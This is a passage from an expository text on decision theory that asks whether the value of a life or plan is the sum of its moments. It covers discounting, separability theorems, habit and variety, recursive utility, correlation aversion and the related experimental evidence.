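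## Whether the value of a life or plan is the sum of its moments

For choices over time, the usual counterpart of expected utility is the discounted sum, which adds the utility of each period and gives later periods less weight. Samuelson proposed it in 1937, and economists soon used it to describe behaviour and to judge public policies.

### The discounted sum

Suppose a plan gives someone consumption c₀ this year, c₁ next year and so on up to year T. Its discounted sum is

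V = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + … + δᵀu(c_T), where δ = 1/(1 + ρ).

The discount rate ρ measures how much less she cares about utility for each year of delay. If ρ is 25 per cent, then δ is 0.8, and utilities of 10, 5 and 10 in three successive years are worth 10 + 4 + 6.4 = 20.4. Moving the bad year to the end raises the total to 21.2. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) point out in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* that discounting always favours having the best outcome first and the worst last. It therefore favours a falling standard of living over a rising one made up of the same years.

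Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's real aim with the formula was to measure utility. Samuelson hoped to infer the sizes of utility differences, not just their order, from how someone spreads her spending over time. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a sum, and he denied that it had any connection with welfare.

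Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, identify two assumptions in the discounted utility formula. The first is consumption independence, under which someone's well-being in one period doesn't depend on what she consumes in any other. A diner who tires of eating the same dish violates it. The second is utility independence, under which the distribution of utility over time makes no difference apart from discounting. Someone who prefers a steady life to a turbulent one with the same total utility violates this assumption.

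### Conditions for a sum

Debreu's theorem, which Carlsmith applied to planets, also applies to days. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, distinguishes weak from strong separability. Under weak separability, a preference between two plans that differ on a single day does not depend on what happens on the other days. Strong separability, which Debreu's theorem requires, extends this to plans that differ on any number of days. If at least three days matter, any continuous ranking that meets this stronger condition can be represented as a sum of the values of each day.

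With only two days, strong separability requires no more than weak separability, which doesn't guarantee a sum. Suppose someone values two days at the sum of their pleasures plus the smaller of the two. More pleasure on either day is always better, so her preferences satisfy both conditions. She finds (0, 3) as good as (1, 1), since both score 3, and (1, 5) as good as (2, 3), since both score 7. If a sum of separate values for each day represented her ranking, adding these two equations and cancelling the shared terms would make (0, 5) exactly as good as (2, 1), but they score 5 and 4. An extra condition called double cancellation excludes such cases.

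Debreu's sum allows a different function for each day. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, looked for conditions on endless streams that lead to discounting. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a simplified version. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy three further conditions:

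- Sensitivity: what happens in the first period sometimes makes a difference.
- Initial-tradeoff independence: how someone trades today against tomorrow does not depend on what comes later.
- Stationarity: if two streams start with the same period, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period does not change which stream is better.

Koopmans applied his axioms to every possible stream, which unintentionally forced utility to be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this by considering only streams that are as good as some constant stream and for which the very distant future has little effect on preferences.

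Stationarity extends the independence of the first two periods to later ones, which produces a sum V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …, and it also explains the constant discount factor. If two streams share their first day, V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + … must rank the remaining days as V₁(x₂) + V₂(x₃) + … does. Two sums that represent the same ranking differ only in scale and shift. So V₂ is δ times V₁, V₃ is δ times V₂, and so on, apart from added constants that do not affect the ranking. A utility of 1 in every period is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which is finite only if δ is below 1. Koopmans could therefore derive impatience, at least for broad classes of streams, from conditions that do not include it.

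Evidence against constant discounting is not evidence against adding, because a sum doesn't require constant discounting. *Four days later in Cincinnati* describes the quasi-hyperbolic rule, which gives a weight of 1 to something that happens now and βδᵗ to something t days away. If β is 0.7 and δ is 1, someone prefers 10 units of pleasure today to 11 tomorrow, because the 11 are worth only 7.7 to her today. But she prefers 11 units in five days to 10 in four, because the 11 are worth 7.7 to her and the 10 are worth 7. On the fourth day, she will change her mind. She violates stationarity, yet on any given day she still ranks plans by a sum. Conversely, someone whose discount factor depended on how good the day had been could satisfy stationarity without ranking plans by any sum.

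### Curry and pizza

Suppose someone prefers curry to pizza on the night after a pizza, but pizza to curry on the night after a curry. Let a(x) be the value of eating x on the first night and b(x) the value of eating it on the second. If she ranks two-night plans by a sum, then

a(pizza) + b(curry) > a(pizza) + b(pizza), so b(curry) > b(pizza)

a(curry) + b(pizza) > a(curry) + b(curry), so b(pizza) > b(curry).

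No values satisfy both inequalities, and discounting can't help because both compare meals on the second night. Her preferences aren't odd, yet they violate even weak separability. Frederick and colleagues give a similar example with Italian and Thai restaurants, and report that neither Samuelson nor Koopmans saw a compelling reason to assume consumption independence. Samuelson expected his choice between wine and milk today to depend on how much wine he drank yesterday and would drink tomorrow.

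Fixed values for meals also can't reflect a preference for variety. In an example from Collins's *Delayed gratification, spread and variation*, someone's favourite meal is lasagna, and she can have it every night for a week or alternate it with other dishes. If each dish's value is the same every time she eats it, lasagna every night has the highest total.

### Habit, anticipation and memory

Habit has the opposite effect to variety, because past consumption makes someone want more of the same. Economists often model it by making utility depend on cₜ − hcₜ₋₁, this year's consumption minus a fraction h of last year's. If h is 0.5, spending £20,000 counts as £10,000 after a year at £20,000, but only £5,000 after a year at £30,000. With a concave utility function, an extra £1,000 is worth more after the £30,000 year. If h is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary sum.

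Tomas Havranek, Marek Rusnak and Anna Sokolova collected 597 estimates of habit from 81 studies in *Habit Formation in Consumption: A Meta-Analysis* (2017). The estimates averaged 0.4 overall, 0.6 in studies of whole economies and 0.1 in studies of households or individuals. The studies of households and individuals are better evidence about people's preferences, because total consumption in an economy can respond slowly for reasons other than habit. Their lower average suggests that habit is a real but modest reason not to value a life or plan as the sum of its moments.

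People also enjoy events before and after they happen. *Memorable Consumption* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Larry Samuelson, 2016) explains honeymoons and other purchases that seem inconsistent with a desire to spread consumption evenly by the enjoyment that memories bring in later years. Someone may likewise postpone a treat to look forward to it. Such cases violate consumption independence, but not necessarily utility independence. The pleasure of remembering a honeymoon occurs at particular times, so one can count it then and still add up the total.

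### The shape of a life

The order of events raises a deeper problem. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends with success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Even if both contain the same total momentary well-being, he expects most people to think the life that improves is better. He also finds it implausible that a bad childhood permanently lowers the value a life could reach, as it would if that value were a sum of moments.

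A preference for improvement doesn't by itself rule out a weighted sum. If the two halves of one life are worth 2 and 8, and those of another are worth 8 and 2, counting the second half double ranks the improving life higher, 18 to 12. Michael Slote suggested that goods matter more when they come late in life. Velleman disagrees, and thinks that a politician offered ten years of success either in his thirties or in his fifties, and told nothing else, would probably be indifferent. He would care whether the success ended a long struggle or came before a collapse.

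No set of weights can account for Velleman's example of two marriages. In one life, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the same ten troubled years lead to happiness with the first spouse. Velleman supposes that at each moment the person is equally well off in both lives, but thinks the second life may be better because the early struggles were not wasted. If he is right, the value of a life isn't a sum or any other function of its momentary values, because these two lives have the same values in the same order.

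That conclusion is much stronger than a preference for improvement, and the judgement behind it is easier to doubt. Someone who thinks ten years of her life were wasted will probably feel worse about them later, so it is hard to imagine the two lives being equally good at every moment.

### Evidence on sequences

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 visitors to a Chicago museum to plan dinners for five weekends. Everyone would eat at home on the second and fourth weekends. The visitors chose between A and B, and then between C and D:

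| | First weekend | Third weekend | Fifth weekend | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French restaurant | Home | Home | 12% |
| B | Home | French restaurant | Home | 88% |
| C | French restaurant | Home | Lobster restaurant | 51% |
| D | Home | French restaurant | Lobster restaurant | 49% |

Both plans in each pair have the same fifth weekend, so anyone who ranks plans by a sum and prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. The percentages imply that at least 39 per cent of the visitors chose both B and C. No discount rate or other set of weights can explain this.

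Loewenstein and Prelec explain it by two desires, one for improvement and one for spreading good events evenly. Their formula is

V = Σuₜ + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|,

where dₜ is how far the utility received up to period t falls short of what an even spread would have provided. A positive β represents a liking for improvement, and a negative σ a dislike of uneven spreads. In a version with only three weekends, let dinner at home be worth 0, the French restaurant 1 and the lobster restaurant 2. If β is 0.2 and σ is −0.4, French food on the first weekend scores 0.4 and on the second 0.73. With lobster on the third weekend, the scores become 2.8 and 2.6, which reverses the preference.

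Other findings in the same paper are weaker evidence against adding. Of 82 Harvard students who preferred a French restaurant to a Greek one, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two, but when they had to schedule both dinners, 57 per cent put the Greek one first. The pattern was the same when a dinner at home replaced the Greek one. Since people usually eat at home, the two questions offered practically the same choice in different words. Any theory that assigns fixed values to outcomes has trouble explaining this, whether or not it adds them.

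*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) reports an experiment in which 32 participants each went through two painful trials. In one, they held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 chose the longer one. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, so it is worse on any sum that counts every painful moment against a trial. However, the participants chose from memory, and the milder ending may have made the longer trial seem less painful in retrospect. Their choice is therefore poor evidence that they would prefer the longer trial if they remembered both accurately.

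Frederick and colleagues observe that people generally regard their violations of many expected utility principles as mistakes, but not their departures from the discounted sum. Someone who wants curry after pizza has no reason to change her mind when she learns that her preference is not additive.

### Including the past in each moment

A defender of the sum can reply that "curry" is an incomplete description of a meal. Suppose that, from the second night on, either dish is worth 5 if it differs from the previous night's dish and 3 if it is the same. The nightly values can then be added, and variety has the higher total. Schwarz's textbook gives the same kind of reply for someone who likes wine but not on consecutive days. It suggests that when separability fails, the description of each day may have left out something the person cares about.

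Under the new description, Debreu's theorem no longer guarantees that a sum fits the person's preferences. The theorem assumes that any event on one day can be combined with any event on another, but "curry after pizza" cannot follow a night of curry. One therefore has to check directly whether a sum fits.

The more history each moment's description includes, the fewer preferences additivity rules out. With two dishes, there are 1,024 possible plans for ten nights. If the value of each night depends only on that night's dish and the previous night's, six numbers are enough to rank all the plans, two for the first night and the same four for every later night. This is still a substantial restriction, and the museum experiment counts against it. Loewenstein and Prelec show that even a sum with terms for pairs of neighbouring weekends must rank A and B in the same order as C and D.

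If the description of each night includes every earlier meal, however, the last night has 1,024 possible descriptions, one for each plan. We can then assign the plan's whole value to its last night and zero to every other night. Any ranking of plans can be written as a sum this way, so additivity no longer restricts the person's preferences.

Broome's treatment of redescription under risk suggests distinguishing outcomes only when the difference could justify a preference. Boredom with pizza passes this test, but so does the whole story of a life if Velleman is right. Broome's extension of Harsanyi's theorem to good at different times provides a stricter test. It assumes that one option is better for a person than another if it is better for her at some time and at least as good for her at every other time. This requires every good in a life to belong to some time. Boredom belongs to the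 evening of the second pizza, and the pleasure of remembering a honeymoon belongs to later years. It is much harder to say when someone receives the benefit of having saved her first marriage.

*A new well-being atomism* (Hersch and Weltman, 2022) defends a form of atomism about well-being. It describes traditional atomism as holding that the value of moments explains the value of longer periods, that a moment's value depends only on what happens in it, and that the order of moments doesn't affect the total. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) argues that a life's shape can matter even if its value is a sum, because a moment's value can depend on what happens at other times. For example, winning a trophy is better for an athlete who trained for years than for someone who wandered into the competition and won by luck.

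Brown raises two objections in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*. The first is that later events would have to change the value of earlier moments. If the athlete's victory went to her head and cost her all her friends a year later, the moment of winning might turn out to have been much less good for her than it seemed. The second concerns Velleman's two lives, which are supposed to have equal totals. If those totals already include the value of relations between times, a sum makes the lives equally good, which contradicts the judgement Dorsey wants to explain. If they don't, including that value gives the improving life a larger total, so the two lives no longer have the equal totals that the example requires.

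Dorsey could reply that the totals were equal only before one counted the relations between times. This reply is consistent, but it makes the sum much less useful, because one must know how the whole life went before one can work out the value of each moment.

### Lives of different lengths

Summing the value of moments can also rank lives implausibly when a choice affects how many moments there will be. In *Aggregating utility across time*, Schwarz compares a life with a single stage worth 10 to a life with eleven stages worth 1 each. The longer life has the larger total, 11, although it seems reasonable to prefer a short and happy life to a long and barely tolerable one. Subtracting 2 from the value of every stage reverses the ranking, with totals of 8 for the short life and −11 for the long one. Moving the zero point like this would not change the ranking of lives of equal length.

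Averaging avoids both problems but creates others. It ranks a long life with every stage at −10 above a short life with one stage at −11. It also implies that someone with six stages at 10 would do better to add one miserable stage at −5, for an average of 7.86, than three tolerable stages at 3, for an average of 7.67.

Schwarz concludes that an agent should assign utilities to whole sequences, without assuming that these utilities break down into utilities for stages. This view is compatible with every preference discussed so far, but it provides no guidance about which sequences to prefer. Adding up the utilities of stages, with a well-chosen zero, provides more guidance but may rank very long lives wrongly.

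### Multiplying instead of adding

One could also multiply the values of periods. Periods worth 5 and 5 add up to 10, as do periods worth 2 and 8, but the first pair has a product of 25 and the second a product of 16. Multiplication therefore favours an even spread, as it does between people in Nash bargaining.

However, multiplying values across time is still additively separable for streams that are certain and contain only positive values. As with the geometric expectation, the stream with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms. *Myopic Separability* (2013) likewise treats log-additive utility as equivalent to the Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies powers of the quantities consumed. The product satisfies Debreu's conditions, so it can't represent a preference for curry after pizza and pizza after curry. It also ranks 2 followed by 8 and 8 followed by 2 equally, so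 it can't represent a preference for improvement.

Multiplying the values of the years in a life gives zero if any year is worth zero. One year at zero followed by forty excellent years has the same product as forty-one years at zero. Improving the other years makes no difference, as with extinction under Harwood's rule. Negative values are a worse problem, because two bad years worth −2 and −3 have a positive product, 6.

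Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa discuss a more flexible form in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976):

1 + KV = (1 + Kk₁u₁) × (1 + Kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

Here each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the value of a plan with the best result in period i and the worst in every other period. The constant K is chosen so that the best possible plan has a value of 1. For two periods with k₁ = k₂ = 0.25, K is 8. The following table compares the rule with an average and a plain product:

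| Values of the two periods | Average | Plain product | Keeney and Raiffa's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A period worth zero now contributes a factor of 1, so it no longer cancels the value of the others. Taking logarithms again turns the product into a sum, here ln(1 + 2u₁) + ln(1 + 2u₂). If the kᵢ add up to 1, K is zero and V is the weighted sum of the uᵢ, k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ. When streams are certain, Keeney and Raiffa's form therefore ranks plans in the same order as some sum, though not always the sum of the uᵢ themselves. The choice between adding and multiplying has further consequences when streams are uncertain.

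Multiplication doesn't solve the problem of different lengths either. Two periods worth 2 each have a product of 4, which is higher than the value of a single period worth 3. If we halve every value, the products become 1 and 1.5, and the single period ranks higher. To compare lives of different lengths by multiplying, we must know what level of well-being counts as 1, just as we must know what level counts as 0 when adding.

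### Past, present and future selves

So far, the person's values have stayed the same throughout her life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) asks how to choose when one's values change. In one of his examples, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

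Pettigrew proposes that a person should take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves, then choose the option with the highest expected value of that average. Suppose Fernando's present self values the gift to charity at 10 and the gift to his children at 6, while his retired self values them at 4 and 9. With equal weights, the gift to his children averages 7.5 and the gift to charity 7. The gift to charity has the higher average if his present self gets more than five ninths of the weight.

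Pettigrew's proposal sums the utilities of different selves, each of which can judge a whole life, including its variety and its story, so it doesn't assume that the value of a life is the sum of its moments. It does assume that we can compare utilities between selves, a problem to which he devotes a chapter. If we double the numbers for Fernando's present self but keep the weights equal, charity wins by 12 to 10.5. Multiplying the two selves' utilities, as in Nash bargaining, would avoid this dependence on scale but would require a zero point for each self. In Nash bargaining, the zero point is what each party gets if they fail to agree, and it is unclear what that would be for Fernando's present and retired selves.

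## Combining risk with time

Most plans are uncertain, so anyone choosing between them has to average over possible states of the world as well as over the moments of her life. The standard rule, discounted expected utility, is additive across both states and moments. If state i has probability pᵢ, moment j has weight dⱼ, and she gets xᵢⱼ at that moment in that state, the value of her plan is the sum of pᵢdⱼu(xᵢⱼ) over all states and moments.

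### Luck that repeats and luck that evens out

Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides what someone consumes in two periods:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating plan | 10, then 10 | 1, then 1 |
| Offsetting plan | 10, then 1 | 1, then 10 |

Both plans give her an even chance of 10 or 1 in each period. A rule that is additive in both directions values each period's chances separately, so both plans are worth ½(1 + δ)(u(10) + u(1)). She is indifferent between them, whatever her discount factor δ and utility function u. Other rules can favour either plan:

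| Rule | Repeating plan | Offsetting plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 11 | 11 |
| Expected sum of logarithms | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Expected square root of the total | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| Expected product of the two periods | 50.5 | 10 |
| Product of each period's expected value | 30.25 | 30.25 |

Someone who prefers the offsetting plan is correlation averse, meaning she wants good and bad periods to offset each other when each period's own odds stay the same. Ranking plans by the expected square root of the total produces this preference, while ranking them by the expected product produces the opposite one. Multiplying doesn't always favour the repeating plan, because the two plans rank equally if we take each period's expectation before multiplying.

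Choices between plans with certain outcomes can't reveal these differences, because the total and its square root rank such plans in the same order as each other, as do the product and the sum of logarithms. The form that Keeney and Raiffa discuss can express any of the three attitudes. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.25, as in the previous section, a plan with one best and one worst period is worth 0.25, while an even chance of two best or two worst periods is worth 0.5. If both weights are 0.75, K becomes −0.89 and the plan with one best and one worst period is worth 0.75, while the even chance is still worth 0.5.

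Correlation aversion seems reasonable to anyone who especially wants to avoid a life that is bad throughout. But it conflicts with the premise of Broome's argument about good at different times, if that premise applies to prospects. The two plans offer the same prospect at each time, so by that premise they are equally good. A correlation-averse person must reply that a bad second period is worse when the first was bad too, even if it feels no worse at the time.

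### One curve for two attitudes

Additivity over both outcomes and time also means that the same function u determines how much someone dislikes risk and how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. Suppose u(x) = −1/x and she does not discount the future. An even chance of 10 or 1 is as good to her as 1.82 for certain, and consuming 10 in one period and 1 in the next is as good as consuming 1.82 in both.

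Economists measure the two attitudes with separate numbers. The coefficient of relative risk aversion is 0 for someone who maximizes expected wealth, 1 for someone with logarithmic utility and 2 for someone with utility −1/x. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures willingness to shift consumption across time. If next year's consumption becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to this year's, someone with an elasticity of 2 raises the ratio of next year's consumption to this year's by 2 per cent. Under discounted expected utility with a power function for u, each number is 1 divided by the other.

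This link causes trouble when economists study saving. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2018) object in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility, and Correlation Aversion* that it has counterintuitive implications. People seem to shift their consumption rather little, which suggests a low elasticity, and a low elasticity implies absurd caution. For example, an elasticity of 0.1 implies a relative risk aversion of 10. Someone that cautious would rather have £54,000 for certain than an even chance of £50,000 or £100,000.

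### Recursive utility

David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a more flexible class of rules in 1978. In each period, utility depends on present consumption and on the expected utility of everything that follows:

Vₜ = W(cₜ, Eₜ[Vₜ₊₁]).

Here cₜ is consumption in period t, Eₜ is the expectation given what the person knows in that period, and W is a function that rises with both arguments. If W(c, v) = u(c) + δv, applying the formula repeatedly gives discounted expected utility. Other choices of W allow the future to enter nonlinearly.

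Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin introduced the best-known version in 1989:

Uₜ^ρ = (1 − β)cₜ^ρ + β(Eₜ[Uₜ₊₁^α])^(ρ/α).

The person first reduces her uncertain future to a certainty equivalent, (Eₜ[Uₜ₊₁^α])^(1/α). This is a quasi-arithmetic mean, and her relative risk aversion is 1 − α. She then combines the certainty equivalent with present consumption in a second quasi-arithmetic mean, where ρ controls how much she minds unevenness over time. Her elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the future. Both α and ρ must be below 1, and if either is zero, the corresponding mean requires a logarithmic version. If α = ρ, the formula gives discounted expected utility again.

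In a two-period example, each period has a weight of ½, and utility in the last period equals consumption. If α = −1 and ρ = ½, relative risk aversion and the elasticity of substitution are both 2. The person will consume 4 today, and a coin toss determines whether she consumes 10 or 1 tomorrow.

If the toss takes place tomorrow, the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's consumption is 1.82. Combining this with today's 4 gives (½√4 + ½√1.82)² = 2.80. If the toss takes place before she consumes anything today, she will learn whether she gets 4 today and 10 tomorrow, which is worth 6.66, or 4 today and 1 tomorrow, which is worth 2.25. The certainty equivalent of these two values is 3.36.

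She therefore prefers the early toss, although the news can't change what she consumes. She would give up almost 17 per cent of her consumption in both periods to learn the result sooner. The next table compares her with two other people. In the repeating and offsetting plans, the coin lands before the first period.

| | α = −1, ρ = ½ | α = ½, ρ = ½ | α = ½, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
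| Elasticity of substitution | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Repeating plan | 1.82 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Offsetting plan | 4.33 | 4.33 | 1.82 |
| Early toss | 3.36 | 4.16 | 3.34 |
| Late toss | 2.80 | 4.16 | 4.16 |

Only the person with α = ρ is indifferent about both correlation and timing. In general, someone who follows this formula prefers early resolution exactly when her relative risk aversion exceeds 1 divided by her elasticity of substitution, that is, when α is below ρ. The same condition makes her correlation averse on the repeating and offsetting plans.

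The early and late tosses give the same overall chances of the same consumption. Anyone who prefers one to the other therefore rejects the assumption, built into the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, that a lottery over lotteries is equal to the simple lottery with the same chances. She can still satisfy independence at each stage. Her plans are also consistent over time, because each period's value already uses the formula she will apply when that period comes.

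### What early news is worth

Economists use recursive utility widely, including in studies of asset prices, international risk sharing, climate change and the welfare costs of economic disasters (Meissner and Pfeiffer, 2017). *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) criticizes researchers for choosing plausible values for risk aversion and substitution without checking what those values imply about timing.

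Their main target is the long-run risk model, which Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed in 2004 to explain, among other things, why shares earn so much more than safe assets. In this model, consumption growth has a small component that persists for a long time, so one bad shock worsens a person's prospects for years. Epstein and colleagues ask what fraction of her consumption, now and in every later period, she would give up to have all this risk resolved next month. They call this fraction the timing premium:

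| Consumption growth | Relative risk aversion | Elasticity of substitution | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from month to month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Long-run risk | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Rare disasters with a constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters with a persistently changing probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

The person in the long-run risk model would give up 57 per cent of her consumption to remove all the risk, and 31 per cent just to learn the outcome early.

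Epstein and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would pay so much for information she cannot use. They consider two reasons she might. Kreps and Porteus suggested that early news might help with plans the model leaves out, but someone would have to describe plans that could justify so large a premium. Early news might also relieve anxiety, but that can't be what these models represent. Anxiety should make a risk harder to bear the longer one has to wait for the result, so a person's willingness to take the same gamble would change as the date approached, and recursive utility rules out such inconsistency.

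Epstein and colleagues admit that they judged 31 per cent to be too much by introspection, and they knew of no evidence on how much people would pay. They object more to particular parameter values than to the recursive form. If growth is independent from month to month and relative risk aversion is 10, an elasticity of 0.1 reduces the premium to zero. But with an elasticity that low, the long-run risk model predicts interest rates that are too high or too volatile. The underlying difficulty is that two parameters, α and ρ, control three attitudes: to risk, to unevenness over time and to the timing of news. Epstein regards the sensitivity to timing as a drawback of separating the other two.

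### Why one kind of monotonicity has to go

Rank-dependent utility relaxes independence and still respects dominance. One might hope for a similar compromise when a plan involves both risk and time. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2024), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, show that no such compromise exists. They represent a plan as a grid with a row for each state and a column for each time, and assume that the person's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. They add three conditions:

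- Having more in any cell of the grid is better.
- State by state: replacing what happens in one state with a better stream makes the plan better.
- Period by period: replacing the gamble at one time with a better gamble makes the plan better.

A ranking satisfies all of these exactly when it follows discounted expected utility. The last two conditions seem mild, but together they force preferences to be additive in both directions. The mathematics goes back to André Nataf's 1948 theorem.

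Under the first condition, how the person ranks outcomes in any single cell does not depend on the other cells. The state-by-state condition extends this independence to each row, and the period-by-period condition extends it to each column. W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that when two independent groups overlap, the cells they share, the remaining cells of each, and all their cells together are also independent. Because every row crosses every column, applying this result repeatedly shows that every group of cells in the grid is independent, which is the condition for a sum in Debreu's theorem.

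The repeating and offsetting plans show part of this. Since the coin is fair, 10 on heads and 1 on tails is as good a gamble for the second period as the reverse. Under the period-by-period condition, swapping one for the other in the second period can't make the plan better or worse. That swap turns the repeating plan into the offsetting plan, so anyone who cares about correlation must violate the condition.

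A person who doesn't want to be additive in both directions can still average in two steps, but the order determines which condition she keeps:

| Order of averaging | Keeps | Gives up | Attitude to correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time in each state, then over states | State by state | Period by period | Can be averse, neutral or seeking |
| Over states at each time, then over times | Period by period | State by state | Always neutral |

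Suppose someone adds up her consumption over two years in each state, then applies Buchak's formula with r(p) = p². She will get 2 next year if a fair coin lands tails, and she can choose whether to get 1 this year on heads or on tails of the same coin. Choosing heads gives her a total of 1 or 2, worth 1.25. Choosing tails gives her a total of 0 or 3, worth 0.75, so she chooses heads. If next year's prize comes on heads instead, she chooses tails. Her choice for this year now depends on next year's gamble, though she may think that she has changed only her attitude to risk.

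The opposite order can lead her to choose a plan that is worse however the coin lands. Suppose she bargains with her later self by taking expected consumption in each period and multiplying the results. Before the toss, she prefers the offsetting plan, which gives her 10 then 1 or 1 then 10 depending on the coin, to 3.5 in both periods. The offsetting plan has expected consumption of 5.5 in each period, for a product of 30.25, compared with 12.25 for the steady plan. Once she knows the outcome, she prefers the steady plan, because the product for the offsetting plan is now 10. Ann and Bob faced the same conflict when they chose between equal and unequal divisions.

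Li and colleagues recommend averaging over time first in most cases. They think the state-by-state condition is usually the most plausible, because only one state will happen. This advice is good for one person planning her own life but less convincing for groups, because someone who wants to give people equal chances has a reason to reject the state-by-state condition. A group that wants both equal chances and equal results must give up both conditions, so it can't average in two simple steps.

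The theorem assumes that the person can rank every possible grid. She can sometimes satisfy both conditions if she ranks a smaller set of plans, such as those that pay only once. Li and colleagues find this an unconvincing defence of either condition as a principle, because a principle should still hold when new options appear.

### Measuring correlation aversion

Andersen and colleagues tested 413 adults, drawn to represent the population of Denmark, in the autumn of 2009. In one task, participants chose between lotteries that paid immediately. In another, they chose between smaller early payments and larger late ones. A third task varied the correlation between two payments. For example, one option gave a 10 per cent chance of a large payment followed by a small one, and otherwise a small payment followed by a large one. The other gave a 10 per cent chance of two large payments, and otherwise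 two small ones. The probability rose in steps from 10 to 100 per cent. The gap between payments ranged from two weeks to a year.

The three tasks were necessary because someone who avoids two small payments might be correlation averse, value extra money less the more she has, or discount heavily. Andersen and colleagues estimated all three tendencies together. They raised the discounted sum of utilities to the power 1 − η before taking expectations, so η = 0 means indifference to correlation. They estimated η at 0.32, reliably above zero.

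Correlation aversion had a large effect for some gambles. One option offered an even chance of either 3,850 kroner twice or 100 kroner twice, an average total of 3,950 kroner. The estimates imply that a typical participant would give up 1,522 kroner of this average to avoid the risk. Without correlation aversion, she would give up only 910. Assuming additivity also distorted the estimated discount rate, lowering it from 11.4 to 7.7 per cent a year.

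This method depends on the chosen formula for utility. Rohde and Yu (2024), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, avoided that by asking 256 students in Rotterdam how much money today they would consider as good as each payment plan. The plans used for their main results paid €5 or €10 on each of two dates, with equal chances. Depending on the plan, the two payments were always the same, always different, or independent. The dates were today and in four weeks, in one and five weeks, or in one and 24 weeks.

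On average, students valued payments that were always different more than payments that were always the same, by 5.6 to 8 per cent of the value they gave to independent payments. But Rohde and Yu classified 34 to 38 per cent of students as indifferent to correlation and 12 to 17 per cent as preferring it.

They also found a possible violation of expected utility. Independent payments are equivalent to tossing a coin to choose between identical payments and opposite payments, so anyone who obeys the independence axiom should value them between the two. A person who obeys it and prefers independent payments to identical ones must also prefer opposite payments to independent ones. Only 32 to 42 per cent of students had the same attitude in both comparisons.

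This is weaker evidence against expected utility than it appears. Students gave their valuations by choosing from a list of amounts in steps of about €1, roughly the size of the average effect. A student who overstated the value of independent payments by one step would seem averse to correlation in one comparison and attracted to it in the other. Such errors would also help explain why the strengths of the two attitudes were negatively related across students.

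Rohde and Yu paid each student for one randomly chosen decision. As Li and colleagues point out, this method reveals people's true preferences only if they judge each choice on its own, which is another form of the state-by-state condition.

A more general problem is that the experiments measured attitudes to money, while the theories concern consumption. Someone can save a payment or borrow against it. If she treats the repeating plan as a total of 20 or 2 and the offsetting plan as 11 for certain, ordinary risk aversion would make her prefer the offsetting plan, even if her preferences over consumption were additive across both outcomes and time. Rabin's calculation suggests that to be risk averse over such small sums, she would have to consider the total separately from the rest of her wealth, as people often seem to do. The experiments are therefore good evidence that many people dislike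 correlated payments, but much weaker evidence that they dislike correlation in how well they live from year to year.

### Members who discount at different rates

Adding up utility over time causes another problem when the people in a group are not equally patient. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.5 a day and Bob's is 0.9, and they agree to maximize the average of their discounted utilities. If they get the same utility from everything, a day t days away has a weight of ½(0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ). The weights for today and the next three days are 1, 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. The last three are 70, 76 and 81 per cent of the previous day's weight, and this percentage approaches 90 for distant days.

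The group therefore has no constant discount rate, although both members do. For any discount factors a and b and weights w and 1 − w, a constant rate would require the weight of the second day to be the square of the weight of the first. But

wa² + (1 − w)b² − (wa + (1 − w)b)² = w(1 − w)(a − b)²,

which is above zero unless the members are equally patient or one of them has all the weight. Economists associate this result with Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, who argued that groups of consistent people will be inconsistent over time unless one member dictates.

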